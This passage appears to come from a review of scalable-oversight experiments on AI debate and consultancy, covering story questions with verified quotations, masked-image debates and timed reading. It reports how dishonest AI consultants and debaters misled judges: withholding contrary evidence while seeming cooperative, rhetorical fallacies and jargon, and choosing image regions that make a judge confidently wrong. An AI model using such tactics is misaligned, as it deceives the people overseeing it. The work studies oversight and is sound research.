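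Here the researchers gave the AI web sources for each claim, some accurate and some misleading, but the judges couldn't open them. The judges saw only what the AI cited, so this was partial access. The citations were weaker evidence than the verified quotations in the story experiments because GPT-4o had expanded short search results into longer passages beforehand. The researchers tried to keep these passages faithful, but a quoted line might still be GPT-4o's own wording.

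Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy in consultancy slipped from 61.4% to 60.0%. Each figure covers 448 sessions. The advantage was largest among judges with mainstream views, and the shares *c* and *h* from the formula above show where it came from:

| Judges with mainstream views | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| Wrong answers corrected (*c*) | 43% | 42% |
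| Right answers overturned (*h*) | 13% | 36% |
| Accuracy after | 71.1% | 55.9% |

Debate and consultancy corrected mistakes about equally often. Debate did better almost entirely because fewer people gave up a right answer. Among the sceptics, accuracy rose to 69.0% with debate and 64.3% with consultancy, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

In 140 sessions, the judge started with the right answer and a lone consultant argued for the wrong one. The judge changed their mind in about half of these sessions.

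However, the comparison between the methods has a serious weakness. All 68 people judged consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group, with more practice. They started only about two points higher, so they weren't much better informed. But careful people are probably harder to talk out of a right answer, and debate's advantage was that judges were talked out of right answers less often.

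The experiments in this section differ a great deal in what each side could see:

| Experiment | Judge | What the judge saw | What the AI had in addition | Judge's access to the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* | Non-programmers | The code, the input, both outputs and a search engine | Knowledge of programming and, in the second pilot, a record of the program running | Full |
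| Kenton and colleagues, tasks without an article | AI models | The whole question | More ability, if the judge was a weaker model | Full |
| Khan and colleagues, equal-information tests | AI models | The whole question | Nothing with GPT-4 as judge, more ability with Claude 2 | Full |
| Carro and colleagues | Lay people, AI models | Two statements | For lay judges, knowledge from training | None |
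| Rahman and colleagues | People with strong beliefs | A claim, and whatever the AI cited | Web sources | Partial |

The "full" label fits some of the AI tests better than others. A mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, but a general-knowledge question requires the judge to know the fact already. General-knowledge questions are closer to Carro and colleagues' design.

### Whether results from hidden sources carry over

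The best scores for debate with human judges come from experiments where the judges couldn't read the story. Critics object that these scores may be weak evidence about skill gaps, since an honest debater can win just by finding the decisive sentence. A very capable AI engineer's advantage wouldn't depend on hidden text, because the overseer could read the whole design and still not understand why it would fail.

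Kenton and colleagues' results support the objection, since the same debaters and judges produced a clear gain only when there was an article to quote. Elasky and colleagues share this worry and point out that debate's advantage in earlier research shrinks when the judge can see the passage.

The main reply is that researchers can control an information gap, and the judge has to rely on the debaters to close it. Khan and colleagues add that the judge can then be the strongest model available, which makes it easier to tell good debating methods from bad ones. The NYU researchers had much less control. They couldn't tell how much of the code their judges understood, and they couldn't get the models to exploit what the judges missed.

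Experimental control makes a result easier to interpret, but it doesn't make the result apply to a different kind of gap. The 88% result on hidden stories is therefore not a forecast of how well people would judge a superhuman engineer's design.

The disappointing results with full access are also weak evidence. When the judge and the debaters are the same model, there is no skill gap, so debate's failure to help doesn't show whether it can bridge one. That rules out Khan and colleagues' ten benchmarks and one of the four judges in Kenton and colleagues' study. Another of those judges, Gemma 7B, may have been too weak to learn from any argument. The remaining two are the most relevant, and debate gave them a small benefit or none. The NYU pilots and Khan and colleagues' test with Claude 2 had real skill gaps, but the pilots lacked convincing liars and the Claude 2 test may have lacked a competent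 judge.

The two kinds of gap may also overlap more in practice than the objection implies. Full access requires enough time to use the source, and nobody has time to read a program of ten million lines. Overseers of such a program would depend on an AI to point them to the parts that matter, much as judges in the story experiments depend on debaters for quotations. Hidden-source experiments model that situation reasonably well, as long as those parts are easy to understand once found.

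An experiment can test both gaps with the same questions. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two forms, one where only the debaters could see an article explaining the answer, and one with no article. If debate helps with the first form but not the second, the benefit probably comes from the debaters passing on the article's contents.

Anyone testing a skill gap should first check that the gap exists. Judges working alone should fall well short of a perfect score, and the AI should score much higher on the same questions. A consultant defending a wrong answer should also fool the judges fairly often. The NYU pilots failed this last check. They may have failed the first as well, but nobody can tell without a score for judges working alone.

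## Hiding the source: the AI's claims alone or with quotations it selects

A judge who can't open the source has to rely on people or AIs that argue for a particular verdict. Hiding the source tests whether the judge can still work out the truth from those arguments.

The test has two versions, which papers often merge. In one, the judge sees only what the debaters or the consultant write about the source. In the other, the judge also sees verified quotations from the source.

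Suppose a judge must decide why a pilot in a story turned back. With claims alone, one debater can say that the pilot was low on fuel and the other that the pilot had seen a signal, and each can invent details to support their answer. If they accuse each other of making things up, the judge can't tell who is right. With verified quotations, the debater who says the pilot was low on fuel has to find a line that mentions fuel, and the opponent has to explain that line away.

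### A debate with human debaters, turn by turn

For their 2023 experiment with verified quotations, Michael and colleagues hired 19 people, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six members of the research team. The same people debated in some sessions and judged in others. They learned the right answer after every session and met regularly to discuss the sessions that had gone wrong. These judges were therefore much more practised than ordinary members of the public.

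On each turn, a debater could write 750 characters, or about 125 words. Up to 250 of those characters could be quotations, which the software highlighted in yellow. A side panel listed all the quotations so far in story order, so the judge could see how they fitted together. Consultants had twice these limits.

The judge also had 750 characters per turn to ask questions or explain what was still in doubt. The debaters could see the judge's latest probabilities, so they knew who was ahead.

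Each debater's score was the logarithm of the probability that the judge finally gave to their answer. The judge lost 0.05 points for each extra round, but the debaters did not, because a penalty would have encouraged a debater who expected to lose to end the debate quickly.

The table includes the sessions with GPT-4 as debater or consultant. The judges were people throughout.

| Type of session | Sessions | Judge was right | Average rounds | New quotations per round | Judge's average score |
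|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 characters | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 characters | −1.24 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 characters | −1.20 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 characters | −1.16 |

A judge who said 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. Only the judges of human debates did better than that on average, even though judges of human consultancies were right 74% of the time. The penalty for extra rounds explains part of these low scores, about 0.2 points for four rounds. Most of the rest comes from confident mistakes. Before any penalty, a judge who is right 74% of the time would average −0.83 by always reporting 74% confidence, but −1.18 by always reporting 95%.

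*Calibration* is how closely a judge's stated confidence matches how often the judge is right. In human debates, the average gap between the two was 11 percentage points, compared with 16 or 17 in the other three kinds of session. Even in human debates, judges who were at least 95% sure were right only 88% of the time.

### Why consultants quoted more and judges trusted them less

Quotations made up about 40% of what human consultants wrote, compared with 27% for human debaters. Consultancies also ran longer, so their judges saw more of the story (5.8% on average, compared with 3.5% for debate judges).

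Michael and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because judges can trust a debater's own claims more than a consultant's. Nothing backs up a consultant's claims, so the judge keeps asking for more text. In a debate, a claim gains some credibility if the opponent has read the story and wants to refute it but doesn't, so the debater can quote less.

Extra quotations didn't protect judges from dishonest consultants, who can also quote accurately. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. If honest and dishonest consultants were equally common, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones.

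The 74% average therefore depends on how often the consultant is wrong, which the researchers set at half the time. If consultants were right 90% of the time and judges reacted to them in the same way, accuracy would rise to about 85% (0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60%). But a judge who simply believed every consultant would reach 90%, so careful questioning would have lowered accuracy. Real judges would probably trust consultants more if they knew that most were honest.

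GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases and only 74% when it argued for the right answer, perhaps because they could recognise a clumsy lie more easily than they could confirm an honest case. GPT-4 also often repeated itself in debates, where 35% of the text it quoted had already appeared, compared with 3% for human debaters. The AI results show how GPT-4 performed in 2023 with those instructions and are a bad guide to current systems.

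In these four conditions, judges were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4 debaters, and less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 consultants. Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilful debaters make debate more accurate, while more skilful consultants make consultancy less accurate. But neither AI condition differed significantly from either human one, so the pattern could be due to chance.

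### AI debaters and a quotation checker

Khan and colleagues used better AI debaters and tested the effect of debating skill more directly. For each turn, GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 possible arguments, and another model picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. Like the judge, that model couldn't read the story, so it couldn't directly favour the truth.

The quotation checker labelled a quotation as verified only if it matched the story exactly, apart from punctuation and capital letters. It ignored any text that the debater hadn't marked as a quotation.

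A debater can still start a quotation just after the word "not", or quote a character's lie as though it were a fact. Because the checker ignores punctuation, a debater can also present a question as a statement.

The checker works only if judges respect its labels. AI judges sometimes gave weight to unverified quotations despite their instructions. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on the quotations.

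The human accuracies of 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy come from 953 judgments by 21 people, whom the researchers had selected from 30 because they gave good explanations and tended to agree with one another. In seven smaller, earlier experiments with different models, instructions and questions, accuracy was also 86% to 92% for debates in which the judge asked no questions, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one favourable question set.

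Letting the human judge question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. This is surprising, because in pilots by Michael and colleagues, debates were confusing and often ended too early if the judge couldn't speak. The later experiment fixed the number of rounds, which prevents at least the early endings.

When the judge was an AI model, its accuracy rose as debaters became more persuasive but fell as consultants did. The checker may be part of the reason. Stronger debaters used more verified quotations and invented fewer. If the judge trusts only verified text, a persuasive debater has to find good supporting passages, and the right answer usually has more of them. If the judge sees only claims, the most persuasive argument could just as easily be an invented one.

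Khan and colleagues are clear about this limit and say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence.

### Arguments, quotations or both

One of their smaller tests directly compares claims alone with verified quotations. GPT-4-Turbo served as debater, consultant and judge. Depending on the condition, the debaters and consultants gave arguments without quotations, quotations without arguments, or both. The AI judge was least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, in both debate and consultancy.

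Removing the explanations helped because a side that can only quote has to pick from sentences that are in the story. The researchers had chosen questions whose answers the text clearly supports, so the side with the right answer had better sentences to pick from. When both sides can also argue, the side with the wrong answer can give the judge a misleading interpretation of a harmless line, or explain away the passage that should have settled the question.

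Geoffrey Irving, one of the people who first proposed debate, says in Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* that the debaters' advantage in these tests is knowledge. That helps explain why quotations alone worked so well, since a debater can supply a missing fact in one sentence.

Even for story questions, there are good reasons to keep the arguments. Khan and colleagues used both arguments and quotations in their main experiments because people find that more natural to read. Some answers also depend on the mood of a whole scene or on something never stated outright. In 26% of the debates where human judges went wrong, the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. The comparison also included no human judges, and people might find it harder than GPT-4-Turbo to make sense of a few disconnected lines.

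### Missing evidence and withheld evidence

Both research teams read the sessions in which human judges had chosen the wrong answer, then labelled the causes. A mistake could have several causes, so the columns in this table don't add up to 100%. A dash means the category didn't apply.

| Cause of the mistake | Michael and colleagues, consultancy | Michael and colleagues, debate | Khan and colleagues, consultancy | Khan and colleagues, debate |
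|---|---|---|---|---|
| The judge couldn't get the deciding evidence from a dishonest consultant | 52% | – | 74% | – |
| The side with the right answer used the evidence badly | 20% | 46% | 13% | 67% |
| The judge overlooked or misread something in the session | 20% | 38% | 11% | 25% |
| The side with the right answer didn't respond properly to its opponent | 0% | 21% | – | 26% |

The percentages from Michael and colleagues come from only about 25 mistaken consultancies and 24 mistaken debates, so the 52% represents 13 sessions. The 74% is more reliable because it comes from roughly a hundred mistaken consultancies. The studies used different consultants and different judges, so the higher figure doesn't prove that AI consultants were better than people at hiding evidence.

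In a typical failure, the consultant quoted passages that made the wrong answer plausible and avoided those that would have disproved it. The judge suspected this and asked for opposing evidence, but the consultant produced none. An honest consultant would often have had none to give either, so the judge could not tell whether the story lacked such evidence or the consultant was withholding it.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, count a check as evidence only if it has a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the AI responds. Asking "Is there anything in the story against your answer?" doesn't meet this condition, because a liar can always say no, which helps explain why such questions fail. In one of their examples that does meet it, an organiser picks one of a conference schedule's *J* requirements at random and checks it against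 fixed records. A schedule that breaks at least one requirement then has at least a 1/*J* chance of failing.

The judges in the 2023 experiment worked out similar tactics on their own. They asked consultants to extend a quotation in both directions, or to quote from parts of the story that nobody had mentioned. They also argued for the other answer themselves and demanded evidence against it. Consultants learned to seem cooperative and to say that the text contained no contrary evidence.

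Requesting passages at random is the closest a judge can come to a proper check, but it works poorly when only one passage matters. An average story has about 27,700 characters, or 111 pieces of 250 characters. A consultant can quote two pieces per round, or eight over four rounds. If a single piece settles the question, a judge who requests pieces at random has about a 7% chance of seeing it, even if the consultant supplies every piece requested. The chance is much higher when the contrary evidence runs through the whole story. A consultant's refusal to supply a passage would also be a useful warning.

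An opponent makes the search far more efficient. The opponent has read the whole story, has an incentive to reveal any damaging passage and knows roughly where to look. If the opponent presents no such passage, the judge has some reason to think none exists.

That reasoning fails if the opponent is careless. In both studies, the most common problem in debates that judges got wrong was that the side with the right answer used its evidence badly. Khan and colleagues often found that this side had never quoted a passage that clearly proved its answer or disproved the opponent's claim. A judge who inferred from the omission that no such passage existed would have been wrong.

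Both teams find this encouraging, since better AI debaters should miss fewer passages. They may well be right, but better debaters will also defend wrong answers better. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed strategies that would have beaten an honest opponent.

Judges also have to give the opponent time to reply. In the 2023 experiment, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after a single round. Another 8% ended just after the judge switched to the other answer, before anyone could challenge the new reasoning. A rule requiring one more round in both cases would be easy to add.

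Adding an opponent lets the judge hear evidence for both answers and lets each side attack what the other has said. An experiment that compares debate only with ordinary consultancy can't show whether an advantage for debate comes from the rebuttals or just from hearing both sides. *Double consultancy* helps to separate these effects by giving the judge a consultant for each answer without letting the two respond to each other. Recchia and colleagues (2025) report in *Confirmation bias* that the researchers who introduced this design found it the strongest of the alternatives they compared with debate.

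### Human studies since 2025

The debaters and consultants in both story experiments were either people or versions of GPT-4 that are now far out of date. Three more recent studies also used human judges who couldn't open the source, but they changed the subject matter as well as the models. None had a quotation checker like the one in the story experiments, so they extend the earlier work without replicating it.

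The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to this condition, because GPT-4o could cite web sources. The researchers measured judges' confidence as well as their accuracy. Among judges with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the session, confidence rose by 20.0% with consultancy and 9.9% with debate. A consultant can therefore make people more confident in a mistake they had already made, a harm that accuracy scores don't measure.

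Carro and colleagues showed judges only the AI's claims. They required the side arguing for the false statement to keep to one consistent false account, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. This is very similar to the invented stories that a quotation checker is meant to prevent. Human judges still became more accurate after reading a debate.

After reading a debate, some judges answered a question about a different claim on the same subject. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the 57.6% for judges asked about the debated claim. People may have been learning which general account to believe, not just memorising an answer, but the result for the new claims wasn't clearly better than guessing.

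Confidence was also less informative with claims alone. When Carro and colleagues kept only the judgments in which people rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100, accuracy rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Khan and colleagues applied a similar cut-off of 75% to their debates with verified quotations, and the remaining judgments were 94% accurate. The subjects and the confidence scales differed, so the gap can't be attributed entirely to the quotation checker. Still, the comparison suggests that confident judgments should be trusted less when people have seen only claims.

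*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) studies how rhetoric can affect judges who have only claims to rely on. The experiment used four short detective stories with known culprits. Two AI debaters read each story, and one accused the culprit while the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of the 369 judges read one debate but could not see the story or ask questions. The debaters were told not to invent facts, but the judges couldn't check whether they had complied.

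Each debate had six turns, two to describe the case, two to argue and two to reply. In most versions, the researchers had an AI rewrite one side's arguments and replies in one of four ways:

- by using an early piece of information as an anchor for the rest of the argument;
- by including logical fallacies;
- by using technical or legal jargon;
- by making the argument longer, with an extra supporting reason.

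On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). It helped either side, whether or not the verdict was guilty, so a truthful debater could also benefit. The four techniques had similar estimated effects, between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one technique.

These figures probably overstate how well rhetoric would work in a real debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it had changed the verdict of at least one of six AI models and had pushed none the other way. More importantly, they left the opponent's turns unchanged, so the opponent was still replying to the original argument and couldn't point out a fallacy or object to the jargon. Nor could the opponent introduce new evidence, which is one of an opponent's main roles. The study shows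 that rhetoric can sway human judges, but it doesn't show that debate fails to correct for it.

The truthful side always spoke first in two of the four stories and second in the other two. The judges were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to speaking order, but with only four stories, it could also mean that two of the mysteries were harder. Swapping the order within each story would have distinguished between these explanations.

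If the two groups were about equal in size, the judges were right only about 52% of the time overall. That is far below the 88% in the story experiments, but it isn't a fair measure of how useful a quotation checker is. The researchers had chosen the innocent suspect whom earlier readers found most suspicious, and even someone with the whole text might get the mysteries wrong. Without a full-text baseline, nobody can tell how much of the difficulty came from hiding the story.

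Among the 242 judges who explained their verdicts, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest were right 46% of the time. This fits the earlier finding that quotations helped an AI judge more than arguments did. But the judges chose what to focus on, so telling everyone to look for physical evidence might not raise accuracy as much. It could lower accuracy when judges see only the debaters' claims, because a debater who ignored the instruction to stick to the facts could invent physical evidence as easily as any other kind.

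## Masking most of an image: random parts against chosen parts

A judge who reads a debater's quotations sees only a small part of the story, chosen by someone with a stake in the verdict. If the judge goes wrong, the reason could be how little the judge saw or who chose it. Images make these two causes easy to separate, because a researcher can reveal the same number of pixels at random or let a debater choose them.

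### Four or six pixels of a handwritten digit

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) masked most of each image in MNIST, a standard set of small images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network, not a person. They trained it to name a digit from four or six random pixels and then stopped its training.

In the debate version, two programs saw the whole image. One backed the true digit and the other a false one. They took turns uncovering one pixel at a time, without using words. Both searched ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does, and could test how the judge would react to any set of pixels.

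| Pixels shown | Judge right, random pixels | Honest side wins, lie can change | Honest side wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 59.4% with six random pixels to 88.9% with six pixels in the last column. The two figures come from different tasks, because the judge picks from ten digits with random pixels, while in the last column it compares only the true digit with the liar's. Having only two options helps the honest side less than it seems to, because the liar could use whichever of the nine false digits worked best. But the honest debater could choose different pixels against each lie.

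The middle column gives a fairer comparison because the judge picks from all ten digits using a single set of pixels, and any wrong guess counts as a win for the liar. On that measure, debate improves on random pixels by about 12 points with four pixels and 15 with six.

In every condition, only pixels with ink could appear, so "random" meant a random choice among inked pixels. An honest debater therefore couldn't prove that a digit was not an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. Most successful lies involved an 8 or a 9, such as passing off a 5 as an 8. With four pixels and a liar who could change the false claim, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when moving second and only 51.0% when moving first.

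The experiment shows that debaters can choose pixels that are better than random ones. It doesn't show whether two debaters are needed, because it had no condition in which one interested party chose all the pixels.

### A hidden photograph and one pixel each

Irving and colleagues also built a version for people. Two human debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the human judge can't see, and one debater has to lie. The debaters describe the picture and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background. Each debater may uncover one pixel per game.

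One pixel can be enough because the debaters can narrow their disagreement to its colour. In the paper's example, the honest debater says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, and the liar says it's a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. The liar could also reveal a pixel to refute a false claim about its colour, so a debater who doesn't use the reveal in effect accepts the other's claim.

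The honest player usually won in informal games, but the researchers published no win rates. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that a judge can ask both players to name as many details as they can in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone describing a real photograph and hard for someone inventing one. An AI might invent details just as fast, so a judge who catches human liars this way might not catch an AI.

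Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, ran a similar game with AI models but didn't show the judge even a single pixel. The judge, a language model that couldn't process images, read descriptions and arguments from models that could see the picture and defended the answers they believed. With the weakest of four models as a consultant, the judge was right 46.5% of the time, compared with 59.3% in that model's debates. With the strongest model, the figures were 59.9% and 60.5%. An opponent therefore helped most when the first model was often wrong. The judge also got two descriptions of the image in a debate but only one in a consultancy, which may account for some of the gain.

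### Four cells out of 36

In 2026, researchers rebuilt the pixel experiment and added the missing consultancy condition. They divided each image into 36 cells and showed the judge four, which allows 58,905 different masks. The judges were again small neural networks, so none of the results below describe people.

The experiments used MNIST, FashionMNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of animals and vehicles), each with ten categories. They also used a "whitened" version of each dataset, which removes the simplest statistical differences between categories, so the judge must rely on subtler patterns.

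Consultancy and debate worked differently here than in the story experiments. The consultant chose its own answer, picking whichever one it could make the judge most confident in, whether or not it was true. In the debates below, the first player chose its answer the same way, and the second chose cells that would lower the judge's confidence in that answer.

The first judge had trained only on random cells and learned nothing during the test. The table shows how often it named the right category after seeing four cells in each case.

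| Images | Random cells | Consultant's cells | Debaters' cells (four turns) | Most helpful cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 90.4% | 89.9% | 99.2% |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 72.0% | 75.8% | 99.7% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7% | 72.6% | 77.4% | 90.5% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 50.6% | 64.3% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 40.9% | 42.9% | 70.2% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 31.5% | 33.3% | 67.4% |

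On whitened FashionMNIST, the judge did worse with cells the consultant chose than with random ones, even though the consultant had seen the whole image. On both versions of CIFAR-10, the consultant's choice made almost no difference.

To find the most helpful cells, the researchers took the answer of a second network that had seen the whole image, then searched all 58,905 masks for the one that made the judge most confident in that answer. The judge's 99.2% accuracy on MNIST therefore doesn't mean that it can reliably read a digit from four cells. The second network's accuracy was also 99.2%. On FashionMNIST, both were wrong about 9.5% of the time, and the judge seems to have repeated the second network's mistakes. Someone could presumably choose masks in the same way to make the judge give a wrong answer.

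### A consultant that searches harder

The researchers could also weaken the consultant by having it show a mask drawn at random from, for example, its best 100 or best 10,000, instead of the single best mask for its purpose. At the weakest setting, it drew from all the masks and backed the answer that the judge favoured on average across them.

That average is surprisingly accurate. On MNIST, the weakest consultant backed the right digit 93.5% of the time, because the judge's errors on different masks largely cancel out. The strongest consultant did so only 90.4% of the time. On whitened MNIST, the figure fell from 94.7% for the weakest consultant to 72.0% for the strongest, the largest fall in the study. The judge was trained on random cells and handles a typical mask fairly well. But a few unusual masks make it very confident in a wrong answer, and a search for maximum confidence tends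 to find them.

The judge's own accuracy, however, first rose on five of the six sets as the consultant chose better evidence, and fell only as the consultant neared full strength. On whitened MNIST it rose from 58.0% with random cells to a peak of 79.5%, then fell to 72.0%. An experiment with a mediocre consultant could therefore make consultancy look safer than it would be with a stronger one.

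In debate, with both players at full strength, the first player's answer was right more often than the consultant's on all six sets, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But even at its best setting, debate was at most 2.9 points better than the weakest consultant, which did not try to choose good cells. The opponent seems to have helped mainly by keeping the first player from choosing masks that fool the judge.

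### A judge that knows how the cells were chosen

In a second set of tests, the researchers trained each judge on the cells that consultants or debaters chose, and debate's advantage disappeared. The table shows the judge's accuracy on MNIST, where the second player was still only a critic.

| What the judge saw | Consultancy | Two-turn debate | Two-turn, shuffled | Four-turn debate | Four-turn, shuffled |
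|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells only | 95.8% | 92.3% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 73.7% |
| Cells and the first player's answer | 94.4% | 93.3% | 94.1% | 88.9% | 87.9% |

On whitened FashionMNIST, judges that saw the answer scored 75.5% with consultancy and 75.3% with two-turn debate, while the untrained judge scored 50.6% with a consultant. Some of that improvement may come from a weaker opponent, since the consultant facing the trained judge searched 1,296 random masks instead of all 58,905. But the untrained judge scored at most 63.2% against any setting of the weakened consultant, so training probably explains much of the gain. Four-turn debate did worse than two-turn debate nearly everywhere, and the researchers had no clear explanation.

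When the judge could see the first player's answer, it almost always adopted it, but it was still right 94.4% of the time in consultancy. Its training had penalised it for accepting false answers when the cells showed they were false, so giving the correct answer was usually a player's best way to gain the judge's confidence.

The shuffled columns test whether it matters which player revealed each cell. The judge got the same four cells, but the record of who chose each one was scrambled. When the judge was given only the cells, scrambling lowered its score by 5 points in two-turn debates and 11.5 in four-turn debates. When it was also given the first player's answer, scrambling made little difference. The judge may have been using the record mostly to infer which digit the first player was arguing for. The networks differed somewhat between the two rows, so comparisons within a row are safer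 than comparisons between rows.

Small changes to the rules had large effects:

- If the second player also had to name a digit before the cells appeared, it often named the same one as the first. Neither player then gained anything by showing useful cells, and a judge that saw only the cells scored about 58%, no better than with random ones.
- If the second player named its digit after all the cells were visible, the same kind of judge scored 87.8% in two-turn debates.
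- If the researchers trained the judge only to rate whether the first player's answer was correct, the players' answers mostly fell to chance, about 10%. The researchers recommend asking for a probability on every possible answer.

They also let players attach a one-bit message to each cell, as a minimal kind of argument. The players mostly used it to repeat the answer the judge already had, and accuracy barely changed. This result is weak evidence about arguments in words, which can explain why a cell matters.

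### What people can do with masked material

Very few experiments have asked people to judge an AI's answer from blurred, cropped or redacted material. None seems to have compared parts a debater chose with the same amount chosen at random. In the closest studies, which come from research on explaining AI decisions, people usually guess what the hidden material is without an AI arguing for an answer.

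In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared words chosen by a model with words drawn at random. They showed 110 crowdworkers between 10% and 50% of the words in film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. The model chose the words that best supported its own correct verdict. Gaps of random length replaced the missing words, so workers could not tell how long a review was, and no worker saw the same review twice.

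The model was meant to select representative words. With 10% of the words visible, people were right 61% of the time with the model's selection and 63% with a random one. Each figure is based on roughly 580 guesses, so the difference could easily be chance. A short selection can show a phrase like "life-affirming" without the "not" in front of it. With 40% or more of the words visible, people did clearly better with the model's selection than with a random one.

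Lu, Tolmachev and colleagues (2021), in *Crowdsourcing Evaluation of Saliency-based XAI Methods*, recruited about 3,200 crowdworkers to name an animal or a dish in a mostly hidden picture. They first saw 5% of the pixels, and more appeared after a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Four explanation methods and a random baseline each set the order in which pixels appeared. People did best with Grad-CAM, which reveals broad areas instead of scattered edges. The researchers also ranked the methods with four automated tests that used neural networks instead of people, and none of these tests reproduced the human ranking.

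People can do much worse than networks when most of an image is masked. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept only the 5% of pixels in each CIFAR-10 image that a network relied on most. The networks still classified 92% to 95% of the images correctly, about as many as when they had the whole image. Four people who saw such pixels were right 19.2% of the time. A second network of the same design, trained separately, was right 25.8% of the time on pixels chosen for the first. A mask that works well for an AI judge may therefore not work for a person, so researchers should test masks chosen by an AI judge on people before using them in a human experiment.

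The most similar game to the photograph game with human players is cooperative, so nobody was trying to mislead them. In *Can You Explain That?* (2019), 69 crowdworkers tried to identify a secret image from an AI's answers to questions, and they won more often when the AI also explained its answers.

Blurring and similar damage are a separate issue because they usually affect the whole picture, and nobody chooses what stays visible. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, tested 14 AI judges on answers about images. The judges rejected 42.4% of wrong answers, but only 29.7% when an ordinary explanation was added. The effect persisted when the researchers degraded the images with compression or visual noise. It is unknown whether people would react the same way.

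### Adding a random condition

Any experiment that lets an AI choose what the judge sees should include a condition that reveals the same amount at random. In whitened FashionMNIST, which has ten categories, a judge who saw no cells would guess correctly about 10% of the time. Four random cells raise this to 55.6%, an increase that comes from the amount revealed. Replacing them with the consultant's cells lowers accuracy by 5 points, to 50.6%, while replacing them with the debaters' cells raises it by almost 9. Without the random condition, the consultant's choices would look like they improved accuracy by 40 points over guessing.

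The random parts should match the chosen ones in size and shape as well as quantity, because scattered pixels are harder for people to read than a solid patch. Shen and colleagues made their random words appear in runs for this reason. Each judge should also get a new random mask, since a single lucky one could decide the result. If the AI also argues in words, it should write its argument before anyone selects the visible parts, so that the wording is identical in both conditions.

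In a long story, a random passage is rarely relevant to the question, so judges who see one may do no better than judges who see only the question. A third condition, in which a neutral reader picks the most relevant passage of the same length, would show how much a well-meant selection could help judges.

Judges should also know how the visible part was chosen. Otherwise some will assume that it is a fair sample and others that someone is trying to trick them, and the average result will mix the two groups. One sentence of instructions may not be enough, since the networks that performed well on selected evidence were trained on thousands of labelled examples. Judges could do a few practice rounds with feedback. Telling only half the judges how the selection worked would show how much the explanation helps.

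## Limiting the time to read and look things up

In the masking experiments, a debater or a random draw determined which part of the material the judge saw. Under a time limit, the judge makes that choice and can scroll through the whole story, search for a word or read one page closely.

This condition limits human attention rather than access to information. For example, a company may let a reviewer read every line of a program an AI wrote, but pay for only an hour of the reviewer's time. The experiment tests whether help from an AI lets the reviewer get more done in that hour.

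A story of about 5,000 words takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. At that pace, a judge can read 5% to 10% of it in 90 seconds, and between a sixth and a third in five minutes. Debaters quoted an average of 3.5% of the story per debate in the experiment that Michael and colleagues ran. A judge can read more than that in 90 seconds, but first has to find the right part.

### Ninety seconds, with and without arguments

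In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers had 90 seconds per question, about twice as long as QuALITY's own timed annotators. Each question had one right and one wrong answer. Fourteen freelance writers had read the stories and written arguments of up to 500 characters, each for one of the two answers. They supported each argument with one to three snippets of up to 250 characters from the story.

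Workers could study the question for as long as they liked before starting the timer. The story then appeared alone, with the snippets for both answers, or with the snippets and the arguments. Clicking a snippet took the worker to that place in the story, so anyone who suspected a misleading excerpt could read the lines around it.

The researchers had picked each wrong answer because it had misled skimmers, because careful readers had found it the most tempting, or for both reasons. They report accuracy separately for the three groups:

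| What the worker saw | Tempted both | Tempted skimmers only | Tempted careful readers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 68.0% | 70.2% | 62.5% |
| Story and snippets | 73.3% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 71.7% | 71.2% | 67.7% |

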